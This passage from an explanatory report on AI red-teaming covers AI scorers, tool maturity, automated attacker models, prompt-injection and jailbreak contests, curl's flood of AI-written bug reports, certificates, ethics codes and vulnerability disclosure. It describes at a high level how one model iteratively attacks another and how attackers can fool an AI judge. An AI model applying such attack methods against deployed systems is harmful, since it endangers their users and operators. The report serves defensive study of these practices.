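Suppose the company then repairs the product and cuts the true rate to 0.1 percent. In the retest, the scorer flags about one real success and again about 50 harmless answers. The reported rate is 5.1 percent, so a tenfold improvement looks like almost no change, and the engineers may abandon a repair that worked.

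A person could correct most of this by reading only the 59 flagged answers from the first test instead of all 1,000. They would still miss the real success that the scorer missed, so someone should also read a sample of the answers the scorer did not flag. If the error rates are stable, the team can estimate them from these samples and adjust the result.

Tools do little to encourage this. CSET examined 23 of them, 18 of which could run tests directly on a model, while the other five helped with tasks such as writing prompts. More than half of the 18 used AI scorers. None explicitly provided for people to score answers, and CSET found nothing in the documentation about how reliable the AI scores were. Microsoft's documentation now warns that PyRIT's AI scoring can produce false positives, according to *PyRIT*, an assessment of the tool by the consultancy Rubin Lake. The UK AI Security Institute's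 *Science of Evaluations* page lists a statistical method for checking AI judges, published in July 2025, but teams still have to apply it themselves.

### The Software Engineering Institute's review

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* took its comparison of AI and security papers from a review by the Software Engineering Institute, a research center at Carnegie Mellon. The AI papers left out preparation, scanning, analyzing vulnerabilities, and exploiting ordinary software. *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming* (2025), a summary by the security company Adversa AI, counts ten stages in the security papers and six in the AI ones, which is consistent with those four omissions.

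Adversa AI also reports that 93 of the 99 AI papers studied only direct prompt attacks, and that 8 mentioned responsible disclosure. Hardly any looked at training data or at the databases that models search for answers. The review's other complaints were about weak threat models and immature tools. Many of the tools were research code that nobody regularly maintained.

These gaps are partly a result of reviewing papers. A graduate student who attacks an open model on her own computer has no client or network to scan, so she needs no rules of engagement. The disclosure figure is harder to excuse, since even the developer of an open model would want to know about a flaw before releasing the next version. Eight in 99 is low, even if some researchers told the developer and didn't mention it in the paper.

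Adversa AI says that AI teams miss 40 percent of the value that security teams deliver. It doesn't explain how anyone could measure that, and it has a reason to make the gap look large because it sells AI security.

### Microsoft's eight lessons

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a working team that already did much of what the academic papers left out. They tested complete products and drew eight lessons from more than 100 of them:

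- Find out what a system can do and where people will use it before deciding what to attack.
- Simple attacks are often enough, so a tester doesn't need to calculate a mathematically optimal one.
- Red-teaming and safety benchmarks do different jobs.
- Automation can cover more of the possible risks.
- Human judgment remains crucial.
- Harms such as bias are widespread but difficult to measure.
- Language models make existing security risks worse and add new ones.
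- Nobody will ever finish the work of securing an AI system.

These lessons are reasons to test more than the model itself. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that old problems such as outdated software components and poor error handling remained critical in the products Microsoft tested.

Microsoft's team also described every operation in a standard form. According to SC Media, the form covered the system, the actor the team was imitating, the tactics, the weakness and the effect of an attack. The actor could be an ordinary user, so the form also worked for failures that involved no attacker. CSET's threat models have nearly the same parts, and add what the AI is allowed to do and how someone might defend it.

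The team says PyRIT helped it find vulnerabilities faster and move away from fully manual testing. This is plausible, but it is a company's account of its own tool. The lessons are useful advice from people with unusual experience, but they don't show that following them would help another team find more flaws.

### The charge of security theater

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* argues that companies and regulators present red-teaming as an answer to every risk, while using the term for practices with different purposes, methods and standards of success. A company can truthfully say it red-teamed a model whether twelve employees typed prompts for an afternoon or specialists attacked the whole product for three months, and readers can't tell which unless the company publishes more. The paper accepts that red-teaming may work well in private, but objects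 to vague public references to it as a cure-all. It offers a bank of questions that teams should answer about what they did.

CSET (2025) reports that participants at a December 2024 workshop agreed that AI red-teaming had no established best practices. People also used the term interchangeably with capability elicitation, which means finding out what a model can do. CSET warned that audiences hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe, although testing can show only that a weakness exists.

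Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) points out that a company may report a higher number of harmful outputs because it has tested more widely. If customers or journalists mistake that for a sign of a more dangerous product, the company has a reason to test or publish less.

Official definitions haven't removed the confusion. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), places the practice within the established field of software testing and evaluation. But it also defines AI red-teaming as third-party evaluation, which, read literally, would exclude Microsoft's own red team.

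Supporters of the new frameworks can answer that the practice is becoming narrower and easier to describe. A team that uses Microsoft's five headings has to name the system, the attacker and the harm. A team that names its attacks from ATLAS and publishes its PyRIT settings makes its tests easier for others to repeat. This is a good answer to the criticism that red-teaming is vague, but it does less to prevent red-teaming for show, because a company can still fill in every heading, choose an easy threat and announce that the model passed.

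CSET suggested a more demanding comparison, in which a company trying to show that its safeguards work could run the same attacks on a version of the model without them. If both versions refused the requests, the attacks were too weak to test the safeguards. The result would still depend on the attackers' skill, but the company would find it much harder to present a weak test as a success.

Some of the same people produced both the criticism and the proposed remedy. Anusha Sinha, Michael Feffer and Hoda Heidari worked on both *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* and *From Firewalls to Frontiers*. Subhabrata Majumdar co-wrote *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, which criticizes narrow testing of models, and also helped build garak, a tool for such testing, and co-wrote the paper on it. These people know the subject well, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among several independent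 groups would be.

Computer security has an official catalog of controls, NIST's Special Publication 800-53, which includes red team exercises that imitate an attacker. For AI, the Biden administration's executive order told NIST to work on red-teaming guidelines, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST’s Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) records a meeting intended to help. After the change of administration, CSET was still calling on NIST or a similar body to collect and publish best practices. A voluntary guide such as OWASP's can partly substitute for official guidance, but a client can't assume that a tester follows it unless the contract requires it.

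### How mature the tools are

Rubin Lake's reviews and the UK AI Security Institute's release notes show frequent updates to all three tools in 2026.

| Tool and maintainer | Recent version | Signs of use |
|---|---|---|
| PyRIT, Microsoft | 1.1.0, September 4, 2026 | About 4,500 stars on GitHub and 80,000 downloads in the 30 days to September 30 |
| garak, NVIDIA | 0.17.0, September 2026 | About 9,400 stars on GitHub |
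| Inspect, UK AI Security Institute | 0.3.287, October 31, 2026 | More than 200 ready-made evaluations |

The figures for garak come from Rubin Lake's *Garak*, and Inspect's version comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026). Cankurt had counted 6,900 stars for garak in May, so interest grew quickly over the summer. But stars and downloads don't measure how many people use a tool well, because a star is only a bookmark and one company's automated systems can download the same package hundreds of times.

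Products that depend on these tools are better evidence. Mozilla's AI security program, 0DIN, built its scanner on garak, and NVIDIA put garak into a commercial auditing product. Microsoft built PyRIT's attacks into its AI Red Teaming Agent for customers. PyRIT 1.0.0, released on July 24, 2026, included techniques from garak. An attack added to one tool can therefore reach users of another, much as exploits spread through Metasploit.

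The same release renamed some of PyRIT's basic parts and stopped supporting older code, so existing users had to convert their scripts and stored results. Such changes are normal for a young program, but they make a test from 2025 harder to repeat. Rubin Lake advises companies not to block software releases automatically based on PyRIT's scores, because the scores can vary between runs and someone needs to check them. It recommends trying PyRIT on one application first and comparing its findings with manual testing.

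Outsiders have begun testing the tools. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) used hands-on tests and a gap analysis to assess how well PyRIT could prepare, run and report attacks on AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute has published a playbook of its engineering methods because teams still built much of their supporting infrastructure from scratch, such as safe environments for running untrusted code and systems for tracking requests to models.

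AI red-teaming looks active but not yet mature. Its practitioners now share many attacks and the software to run them, and a beginner can get started in an afternoon, as with Nmap. They have made less progress on agreeing what to test, checking the scorer's accuracy and reporting results that another team could reproduce. Adversa AI thinks the field is where computer security was around 2005, while Rob T. Lee chose 1997. A more useful test of maturity than picking a year would be to give two competent teams the same product, threat model and budget. A client would have good reason to trust the method if both teams found the same serious flaws and rated them similarly, but not merely because they ran the same version of garak and produced similar-looking reports.

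## 2025 to 2026: automated attackers and the demand for human testers

The tools that make AI red-teaming easier to repeat can also replace some of the people who do it. PyRIT, for example, can already use one AI model to attack another. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes manual red-teaming as slow and dependent on skilled professionals, and favors automation under human oversight. Companies may therefore automate much of the work before AI red-teaming becomes an occupation with regular jobs and training.

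### How one model attacks another

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes most automated attacks on language models as a repeated cycle of four steps. An attacking model proposes some inputs, and a program sends them to the target and scores the responses, often using another model as the judge. The program then selects the most promising inputs and uses them to update the attacker, which proposes more. A failed attempt can still help if it scores higher than the one before.

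The update can be as simple as showing the attacking model its best attempts and asking for variations. Reinforcement learning instead trains the attacking model on its scores, so that it produces more inputs like those that worked. Researchers can also use the target's internal workings to calculate changes to the text. That method works well on image recognizers but is unreliable on language models, where one changed word can alter the answer unpredictably.

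An attacker that learns from a judge's scores may learn to fool the judge without causing a real failure, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defenses' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks they tailored to each defense succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

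The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 participants and a first prize of $8,000. Contestants and a search program both tried to hijack AI agents with prompt injections in the same 29 scenarios. In each scenario, at least one contestant succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69 percent of them.

Hundreds of people could work on a scenario, whereas the program had only one run of up to 800 queries. Its results varied a lot between runs, so more runs would probably have helped. If the program had a 69 percent chance of success in every scenario, at least one of three independent runs would succeed in about 97 percent of them (1 − 0.31³). The real figure would be lower, because the program would keep failing at the harder scenarios.

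A comparison with individuals is fairer, though only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75 percent, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than it. A company can also run many copies of a program at once, which it can't do with its best tester. But the program used no strategy that looked completely new to the researchers, and a large group of people still had the advantage of variety.

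*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) seems to show the opposite. The researchers studied 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a free practice site run by their employer, Dreadnode. The site's 30 language model challenges included getting a chatbot to reveal a secret. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5 percent of the time, compared with 47.6 percent for those who worked only by hand.

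People in this study chose whether to use scripts, and those who could write one may have been more skilled to begin with. Automated sessions also averaged about 472 attempts, against 8 for manual ones, so they could succeed more often even if the attacks were no better. An attack that works 1 percent of the time has about an 8 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 8 attempts, and about a 99 percent chance in 472.

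The difference was large on some challenges. On deeptweak, nine of the roughly 16 people who used scripts succeeded, while none of the roughly 17 who worked by hand did. On the most popular challenge, people working by hand did slightly better, with 33 percent succeeding against 27 percent. Mulla and colleagues recommend that people think of promising attacks and let programs try the variations. Their data only weakly support this, since users who combined the two methods solved 63.1 percent of their challenges and those who used only automation solved 76.9 percent. Some who combined them may have turned to scripts only after getting stuck on a hard challenge.

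Both studies suggest that programs are more persistent than people. One script on Crucible got a chatbot to reveal a hidden database table on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have given up. People can sometimes succeed sooner with an unexpected idea. One user who presented the request as a guessing game needed only 12 attempts. Neither study tested whether a program can decide which failures are worth looking for.

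The results are also becoming outdated. The contest used models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, and a better model can be both harder to attack and more capable of attacking others. In computer security, AI-written reports went from mostly worthless to mostly accurate in about a year.

### What happened to curl's bug bounty

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Its bug bounty ran from April 2019 to January 31, 2026, and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, its founder, Daniel Stenberg, blamed the closure partly on "AI slop", plausible-looking reports of flaws that didn't exist. Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), a set of slides, describes one that cited a nonexistent function and a crash that never happened.

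Three or four people each spent at least half an hour, and sometimes up to three hours, on every report. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, Stenberg first tried three measures. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. He also shamed them publicly, which helped a little.

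Reports fell at first after curl stopped paying for them, but they increased again in March 2026, after curl returned to HackerOne without offering money. Most of the new reports were good. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that almost every report now involved AI and that junk reports were no longer a problem.

| Period | Reports to curl | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
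| April 2019 to October 2024 | 477 in total | About 15% |
| 2025 | About two a week in the first half | Below 5% |
| Spring 2026 | More than one a day by May | 15 to 16% |
| Anthropic's scan, November 2026 | 45 at once | 11% |

The better reports were harder on the maintainers, who could no longer dismiss most of them in a few minutes. In *The pressure*, written in May, Stenberg said he was spending almost all his time on them and that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time. AISLE (2026), a company that sells AI security software, says curl suspended vulnerability reporting for a time in July. In October, Stenberg counted about ten new reports a day in his weekly note. Even if only three people spend half an hour each on a report, that is 15 hours of work a day for a small team, and some of its members have only a few hours a week for curl.

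On October 26, curl began handling low- and medium-severity reports in public so that outsiders could help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) acknowledged that this gave attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws, but said the project had to act to survive.

curl was unusual in 2025, when reports to comparable programs such as Ruby and Rails stayed flat or fell slightly. By April 2026, people from many projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, had told Stenberg that they were seeing the same rise in volume and quality. He had asked them in an informal online poll, so their answers don't show how common the problem was.

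Automated tools were still poor at identifying which findings mattered. Anthropic scanned curl at the project's request and reported 45 vulnerabilities on November 5. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg writes that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities, and three weren't bugs. The last report was completely wrong, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

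AISLE had much better results. It says curl accepted 28 of the 29 findings it submitted in August, and that 24 of them became published vulnerabilities. Stenberg, quoted in AISLE's press release, credited the findings partly to "a team of skilled humans". The comparison with Anthropic's scan suggests expert review before submission is valuable, but it isn't a fair test because AISLE searched first and may have found the clearer flaws, and because curl was raising its standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

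AI companies' bounty programs could have similar trouble. An automated grader can check thousands of universal jailbreaks, but a person has to read each report about bias or bad medical advice. A flood of machine-written reports would therefore create the most work in the areas where companies already pay outsiders least.

### Sparing people without losing their judgment

Zhang and colleagues accept that automation can save money, cover more risks and spare people distressing material. They object to treating human time only as a cost. Social media companies used automation to get through more posts faster without giving moderators more support, and many moderators quit or sued. Filters that flagged harmless posts could also add to moderators' work.

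They would rather have tools that reduce the unpleasant parts of testing and leave the decisions to people. For example, a program could write variations on an expert's attack, or turn a realistic image into a drawing that is less upsetting but still clear enough to judge. New testers could train on material that gradually becomes more severe.

curl's experience supports the warning about workload. AI made flaws cheap to find, and the people who had to judge them ended up with more work. A red team that automates its attacks but keeps the same number of reviewers could do the same to its staff, who would have to read disturbing conversations instead of code.

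Automated testing can adapt, but only to a score that people have defined. Zhang and colleagues describe it as relying on broad, predefined strategies, but the programs that Nasr and colleagues tested later in 2025 used a score to adjust their attacks to each defense. A program scored on obtaining weapon instructions won't be steered toward finding that a chatbot gives dangerous dieting advice.

The people who design the tests need to know the users and languages involved, so keeping a person in the process isn't enough to ensure good judgment. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues point out that most collections of attack prompts are in English. An automated attacker built on one could make thousands of attempts and still miss failures in other languages.

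Zhang and colleagues argue by analogy with moderation and did not test their proposed tools on red-teamers. Their proposals are sensible, but the paper doesn't show whether graduated exposure, for example, would make testers more skilled or less distressed.

### How beginners would learn

Security testers have often learned the trade through routine work, such as running a scanner, checking its results and writing up simple flaws for a senior colleague. Beginners in AI red-teaming can reword known jailbreaks, repeat old attacks on a new version of a product and sort the answers. Programs can now do much of this work. Workers at outsourcing firms who write attacks to fixed guidelines are probably most at risk, because clear guidelines also make a task easier to automate.

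Deciding what to test and judging how serious a failure is will be harder to automate, but people usually learn to do both by starting with simpler work. A company that hires only experienced testers saves money but relies on others to train the next generation. Gray Swan's chief executive already says that fewer people are able and willing to red-team the leading models.

This prediction is based on the tasks involved, not on hiring figures. Computer security offers some reason for optimism. Mulla and colleagues compare automated attacks on language models to Burp Scanner and OWASP ZAP, which automated the search for common flaws in websites, and people still test websites for a living. Cheaper testing might also lead companies to test products they would otherwise have ignored. But website scanners mostly left beginners with results to investigate, while a language model can also investigate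 the results and draft the report.

Bounties may also become a less useful way into the field. They never supported many people at curl, where 27 people shared the 69 rewards paid by October 2024 and Harry Sintonen earned about 35 percent of the money. Still, an unknown tester could get a first confirmed finding there, while a beginner now has to find something that AISLE, Anthropic and everyone else with a capable model has missed.

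Beginners can use the same models, but they may learn little by passing on the results. Stenberg suspects that some people who submit AI-assisted changes to curl don't understand them, and the project now limits each contributor to two open at a time.

Red teams could instead pay beginners to check attacks found by automated tools. A trainee would reproduce an attack, decide whether it did any harm and defend that decision to an experienced tester. This would help with the backlog and teach trainees the judgment that automation lacks, but experienced testers would need enough time to teach.

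## 2025 to 2026: certificates and codes of ethics

By late 2026, several companies sold certificates in AI red-teaming, including two that already certified penetration testers. Beginners could pay to take an exam even if they couldn't find a flaw that the automated tools had missed.

### What security certificates test

The CISSP, which the US Defense Department came to require of some staff, is mainly a test of knowledge. ISC2, which issues it, also tests candidates on its code of ethics, and Infosec Institute's *The ISC2 code of ethics* says they must be able to apply the code to situations at work. The OSCP, from the training company OffSec, is a 24-hour practical test of penetration testing, according to *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity* (2020).

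CREST, a nonprofit body founded in 2006, examines individual testers and accredits the companies they work for. To be accredited, a company must pass an audit of its quality processes, data handling and technical methods, which no exam for individuals could cover. But CREST's *Code of Conduct* (2024) states that the organization "does not underwrite the result" of its members' services.

There is little evidence that any of these credentials predicts good work. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) defends certificates by saying that employers prefer people who have them and pay them more, but employers' preferences don't show that certified testers do better work. The paper also cites a survey by ISC2, which sells certificates. Among the paper's own participants, one tester with no certificate listed had found a high-severity flaw in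 an application with at least 10,000 users, while the best find listed for an OSCP holder was of medium severity. There are too few participants to settle the question.

A better study would give certified and uncertified testers the same task. *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018) used a similar approach to examine whether people with more security education or work experience assessed software vulnerabilities more accurately. However, it studied academic courses and years of work rather than certificates.

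A newer problem with knowledge exams is that AI models can pass many of them. *CyberCertBench* (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of security questions, using a typical pass mark of 80 percent to represent a human expert. The best models reached that mark on questions for a Cisco certification and had nearly perfect scores on general computer security. Only one model passed the most specialized set, on a standard for industrial systems, with a score of 81 percent, though newer models may do better. Employers now learn less from a certificate if it only shows knowledge that a chatbot could supply.

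### The new AI certificates

| Certificate | Price | Exam | Intended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSAI+, from OffSec | From $1,749, with the course | A 24-hour supervised attack, then 24 hours for a report | Experienced security or AI staff |
| COAE, from Hack The Box | About $490 for a year's subscription | A seven-day unsupervised attack, with a report | People who have studied its 12-module course |
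| PAPA, from TCM Security | $249, with the course | Two days of testing, then two days for a report | Beginners with some IT knowledge |
| AIRTP+, from Learn Prompting | Not listed on its exam page | Format not listed there either | Experienced security or AI safety staff |

OffSec launched its *AI-300* course on March 31, 2026. The company advertises 50 to 100 hours of material on attacking language models, groups of AI agents and the systems around them. In the exam, candidates attack a simulated company network. Two routes, each with three machines, lead to the same central server. Another machine with an AI weakness is on neither route, and two more have no weaknesses.

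On the exam, a machine with an AI weakness is worth 15 points, one with a conventional weakness is worth 10, and the central server is worth 5, according to OffSec. AI weaknesses account for 75 of the 100 points, and the pass mark is also 75, so a candidate could in theory pass by completing every AI machine and nothing else. But candidates have to move through the network from one machine to the next, so someone who can only jailbreak chatbots is unlikely to pass.

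OffSec encourages candidates to use AI throughout the OSAI exam and warns that they will probably find it extremely hard otherwise. Using AI is realistic, given how much testers now automate, but a pass may partly reflect which model the candidate could afford. The basic certificate never expires, while the "+" version expires after three years unless the holder completes further training.

The COAE followed two days later. Hack The Box's *Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE* (2026) describes a course that the company developed with Google, followed by a full assessment of a simulated company's AI systems. The price in the table comes from Lablist's *HTB Certified Web Exploitation Specialist*, an outside guide to another Hack The Box certificate.

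In *Retex*, Belt, a penetration tester, describes his experience as a certificate holder. His background carried over well to attacks on language models and the software around them, but the mathematics was harder. Engineers train a neural network by adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors. In the attacks Belt had to learn, the tester leaves those numbers unchanged and calculates which changes to the input will increase the error. He found the three modules on this material the hardest and often had to look for explanations elsewhere.

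Such calculations are unreliable on chatbots, where simpler attacks often work, so a COAE holder has learned a difficult skill that many jobs won't require. Belt recommends the certificate, but he also benefits if employers value it. Hack The Box's rules also prevented him from describing the exam tasks.

Little public data shows how many people have these qualifications. Hack The Box wrote in April 2026 that "thousands" had been studying its AI course, while a badge page on its site showed that 430 people had finished it. The page is undated, and finishing the course isn't the same as passing the exam.

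Learn Prompting runs the HackAPrompt jailbreaking contest and the exam for the AIRTP+ certificate, which lasts one year. It invites certificate holders to tell recruiters that they are in "the top 1%" of AI red-teaming experts but offers no evidence for the figure. TCM Security's *Practical AI Pentest Associate* is the cheapest of the three certificates with a listed price and includes a free second attempt.

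Other certificates have similar names but different purposes. CompTIA's SecAI+ costs 276 euros before tax from one reseller. Global Knowledge's *CY0-001 CompTIA SecAI+ Exam Voucher* describes it as a test of securing AI systems and using AI responsibly in security work, so a holder may never have attacked a model. EC-Council's *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP)* does cover attacks, and candidates need either two years of security work or EC-Council's own training to take it.

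Gray Swan offers certificates to people who practice on its contest site. Kahn reports that participants can use them to show their skills, but the certificates date only from October 2026, so employers have had little time to decide what they are worth.

### Accreditation for companies

On August 25, 2026, CREST began accrediting companies that test AI systems. *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) reports that assessors look at a company's expertise, methods, tools and evidence. The standard covers the whole product, including its data sources and any other software the model can control. *Testing the testers* (Compare the Cloud) adds that buyers previously had no independent way to check whether a provider understood the technology.

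Applicants must hold CREST's penetration testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time. This requirement suits a company testing an email assistant, but it would exclude a group of psychologists who test how chatbots treat distressed users.

Buyers could also confuse this accreditation with one that CREST introduced in July for companies that use AI to run ordinary penetration tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* lists the first ten companies to receive it, but the July accreditation doesn't show that any of them can test a chatbot.

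### What employers ask for

Employers in computer security often list certificates in job advertisements, but they also want other things. *What Skills Do Cyber Security Professionals Need?* (2025) found that 140 of 182 advertisements for testers, or 77 percent, mentioned communication. Exams that require a written report do test part of that skill.

Evidence about AI red-teaming jobs is much weaker. Tech Jack Solutions, a careers site, summarizes a few listings. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, wanted at least three years of penetration testing experience, while 10a Labs offered $60,000 to $70,000 for an entry-level post that required a bachelor's degree and an interest in the subject. Tech Jack Solutions considers contest rankings and research more important than years in a job. Learn Prompting, which sells a course, advertises an average salary of $191,000 for AI red-teamers with two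 or more years of experience.

Gray Swan (2025) reported that it had hired more than ten contractors directly from its contests, along with several full-time employees. That is few people compared with the 15,000 members of a Discord channel, but it is stronger evidence of hiring than the certificate sellers offer.

### Codes of ethics and other rules

AI red-teamers have no widely accepted code of ethics of their own. Some are bound by a computer security code of ethics because they hold a security certificate or work for a CREST company.

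ISC2's *Code of Ethics* has four mandatory rules covering duties to society, honest conduct, service to clients and the profession. Members who see another member break the code must report it, and not reporting it may also be a breach. A panel of peers hears the case and can take away the accused member's certificate.

CREST's rules are more detailed. Testers must stay within the contract's scope, protect clients' data and be honest about the limits of their expertise. If a client asks for something illegal or unethical, they must object in writing. They must also avoid disparaging CREST, a rule that protects the organization more than the public. The code applies only to work a company does under the CREST name.

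Under CREST's *Complaints Handling Process (Individuals)* (2025), clients, potential clients and CREST itself can complain about a tester. A member of the public harmed by a badly tested chatbot cannot. GIAC, which certifies people who train with the SANS Institute and others, accepts complaints from anyone. CREST aims to deal with most complaints within eight weeks and keeps its investigations confidential. A tester who loses a qualification can appeal, and CREST's *Code of Ethics* (2022) allows expulsion for a proven breach.

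Confidentiality makes it hard to know how often CREST punishes anyone. In one public case, CREST investigated a few employees of the security company NCC Group for breaking its code and its exam confidentiality agreement between about 2012 and 2014. By NCC Group's own account (2021), the investigators found no evidence that the company had known or that any of its candidates had gained an unfair advantage. The case concerned exam secrets, so it is weak evidence of how CREST treats a tester who harms a client.

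Contest and community rules have narrower aims.

| Rules | Who must follow them | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ISC2's code | Holders of its certificates | Loss of the certificate |
| CREST's codes | Member companies and their testers | Loss of a qualification, or expulsion |
| Gray Swan's contest rules | Contestants | A ban from this contest and later ones |
| Hack The Box's exam rules | Candidates and certificate holders | Loss of the certificate, or legal action |
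| BT6's rule on open data | Members of the group | None published |

CREST's testers must keep a client's information secret, whereas BT6 insists on releasing its data. Each rule suits a particular kind of work, but neither helps much when a test produces information that could kill people.

### A hard case: dangerous biology

Suppose a penetration tester holds a CISSP and works for a CREST-accredited company. A client hires the company to test a health chatbot that runs on another developer's model. One of the tester's prompts makes the chatbot explain, in apparently accurate detail, how to make a germ more dangerous.

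She first has to decide what to record. OffSec trains its candidates to write reports that a competent reader can replicate "via a copy/paste approach". That is good practice for a software bug, but here it would send dangerous text to everyone who gets the report. If she records too little, nobody can reproduce the flaw or judge how serious it is. She could keep one encrypted copy of the exchange and put only the type of attack, the model version and the number of tries in the main report. She should also avoid asking follow-up questions to prove the point, since a more convincing demonstration would contain more dangerous detail.

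She isn't a biologist, and CREST tells testers to consult a qualified colleague about anything beyond their expertise. But anyone she consults will have to read the answer too. The developer may already employ a specialist with permission to see such material, which is a good reason to involve the developer early.

But her contract is with the client. The client can add a filter or take the chatbot offline, but only the developer can retrain the model, and other companies' products may have the same flaw. If the client refuses to let her tell the developer, CREST's code lets her object but doesn't clearly permit her to go further. It requires a written warning when a client overrules advice and the result would be danger or loss "for the Client", but that clause doesn't mention danger to anyone else. Her duty to protect clients' data could even stop her from trying the same prompt on her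 next client's chatbot.

ISC2's duty to society favors telling the developer, while its duty to serve clients favors silence, and ISC2 acknowledges that its code can't replace a professional's own judgment. A private report to the developer would be easier to defend than silence because the public would bear the harm, but the tester might still lose the contract or be sued. Her company could avoid the problem by getting permission for such a report before the test starts.

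Publication is the easiest of the three decisions. The biology would stay dangerous after any repair, so a fixed delay isn't enough. She could publish the type of weakness after the repair and leave out the prompt and the answer. Following BT6's preference for open data would be reckless here.

### Is it too early for certificates?

AI red-teaming doesn't yet have the stable knowledge and roles that the National Research Council wanted before anyone professionalized a security occupation. Much of the work had moved from chatbots to agents by 2026, but a person who earned the basic OSAI in April of that year could still list it as a credential in 2036.

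Rob T. Lee makes a similar argument on robtlee73, writing that the field will define its roles and that the most important AI security job of 2030 may not have a name yet. Belt reports that Lee's employer, the SANS Institute, and GIAC nonetheless planned to release AI security certificates through the end of 2026, some of them about using AI to carry out attacks rather than attacking AI.

Certificates can also keep out capable people. The best performer on Gray Swan's original contest site was a lawyer, who would probably struggle with OffSec's network or Hack The Box's calculus. A crowdworker earning $15 an hour would have to work about 117 hours to pay for OffSec's course. Cheaper certificates for beginners reduce this problem only if employers accept them.

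However, Nick Benson, CREST's chief executive, told Tarre that offering to test AI systems and being able to do it well "are two different things". A hospital that buys a chatbot can't be expected to judge a tester's skill by reading Discord. Clients can't check BT6's claims about its experience, and a screenshot of a spectacular jailbreak may show the one success in a thousand tries.

The practical exams help such a buyer somewhat, because a pass shows that a person can attack an unfamiliar system and write a report, but it doesn't show that the person can recognize bad medical advice. The hospital could learn more by paying a few candidates to spend a day attacking a small test chatbot with known flaws, some of them medical, and comparing their reports. The lawyer from Melbourne could take that test too.

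## 2025 to 2026: where to report a model flaw, and the report that took Claude Fable 5 offline

A tester who wants to tell a developer about a dangerous flaw needs somewhere to send the report. Computer security has spent about three decades building a system for this. AI companies had only pieces of one in June 2026, when a report about Anthropic's newest model reached the White House two days after the model's release. A day later, Anthropic switched the model off for every customer.

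### One bug, four printer makers

Say a student finds a bug in a free piece of software that opens pictures. The bug lets an intruder take over any device that uses the software to display a specially made picture. Four manufacturers have built the software into their printers, but the student doesn't know which ones.

She can report the bug to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon, which was already handling such reports in the early 1990s. Its form accepts reports about any vendor's products, and she can stay anonymous. The staff try to find out who uses the software and contact all four manufacturers privately.

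The bug then gets a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalog. Authorized organizations issue the numbers, each within its own area, and MITRE handles disputes, according to *FLARE-AI*, which describes this system as background to its own proposal for AI. The number lets the student and the manufacturers be sure they are discussing the same bug, and a hospital can later use it to check whether its printers have the bug.

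Someone also scores the bug from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score depends on how an intruder could reach the bug, how hard the attack is and how much damage it would do. Manufacturers can use the scores to decide which bugs to fix first.

Meanwhile, everyone involved keeps the bug secret until an agreed date. If one manufacturer released its patch early, criminals could study it and attack the other three manufacturers' customers. When this embargo ends, the manufacturers release their patches, CERT/CC publishes a note, and the US government's National Vulnerability Database lists the bug. Owners who install the patch are then safe from the bug.

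The arrangement depends heavily on goodwill. A vendor can ignore CERT/CC or dispute a score, and anyone told about a flaw early can break the embargo. Still, it works well enough that governments have based rules on it. American civilian agencies must have a policy for receiving reports, and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to have one too. *FLARE-AI* also cites research showing that disclosure by outsiders makes companies release patches much faster.

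### The same student finds a jailbreak

A year later, the student finds a way of wording requests that gets four companies' chatbots to write malicious software. This time she knows which companies to warn, but has trouble finding anyone to take the report. AI Frontiers found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Their jailbreak bounties covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so malicious software would not have qualified.

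A jailbreak that a researcher reports to one company may not work on other companies' models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the nonprofit FAR.AI, describes running the same attacks on four leading models. The attacks produced hundreds of reliable jailbreaks on the two weakest models and none on the two strongest. A coordinator would therefore have to test the researcher's jailbreak on each model.

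A CVE number wouldn't help much either. The number for a printer bug points to particular versions of a product. Chatbot users often can't see which version they have, and the company can change it overnight, leaving nobody outside the company able to reproduce the flaw. *FLARE-AI* counts only two CVE entries related to machine learning, which must leave out many ordinary software bugs in AI products.

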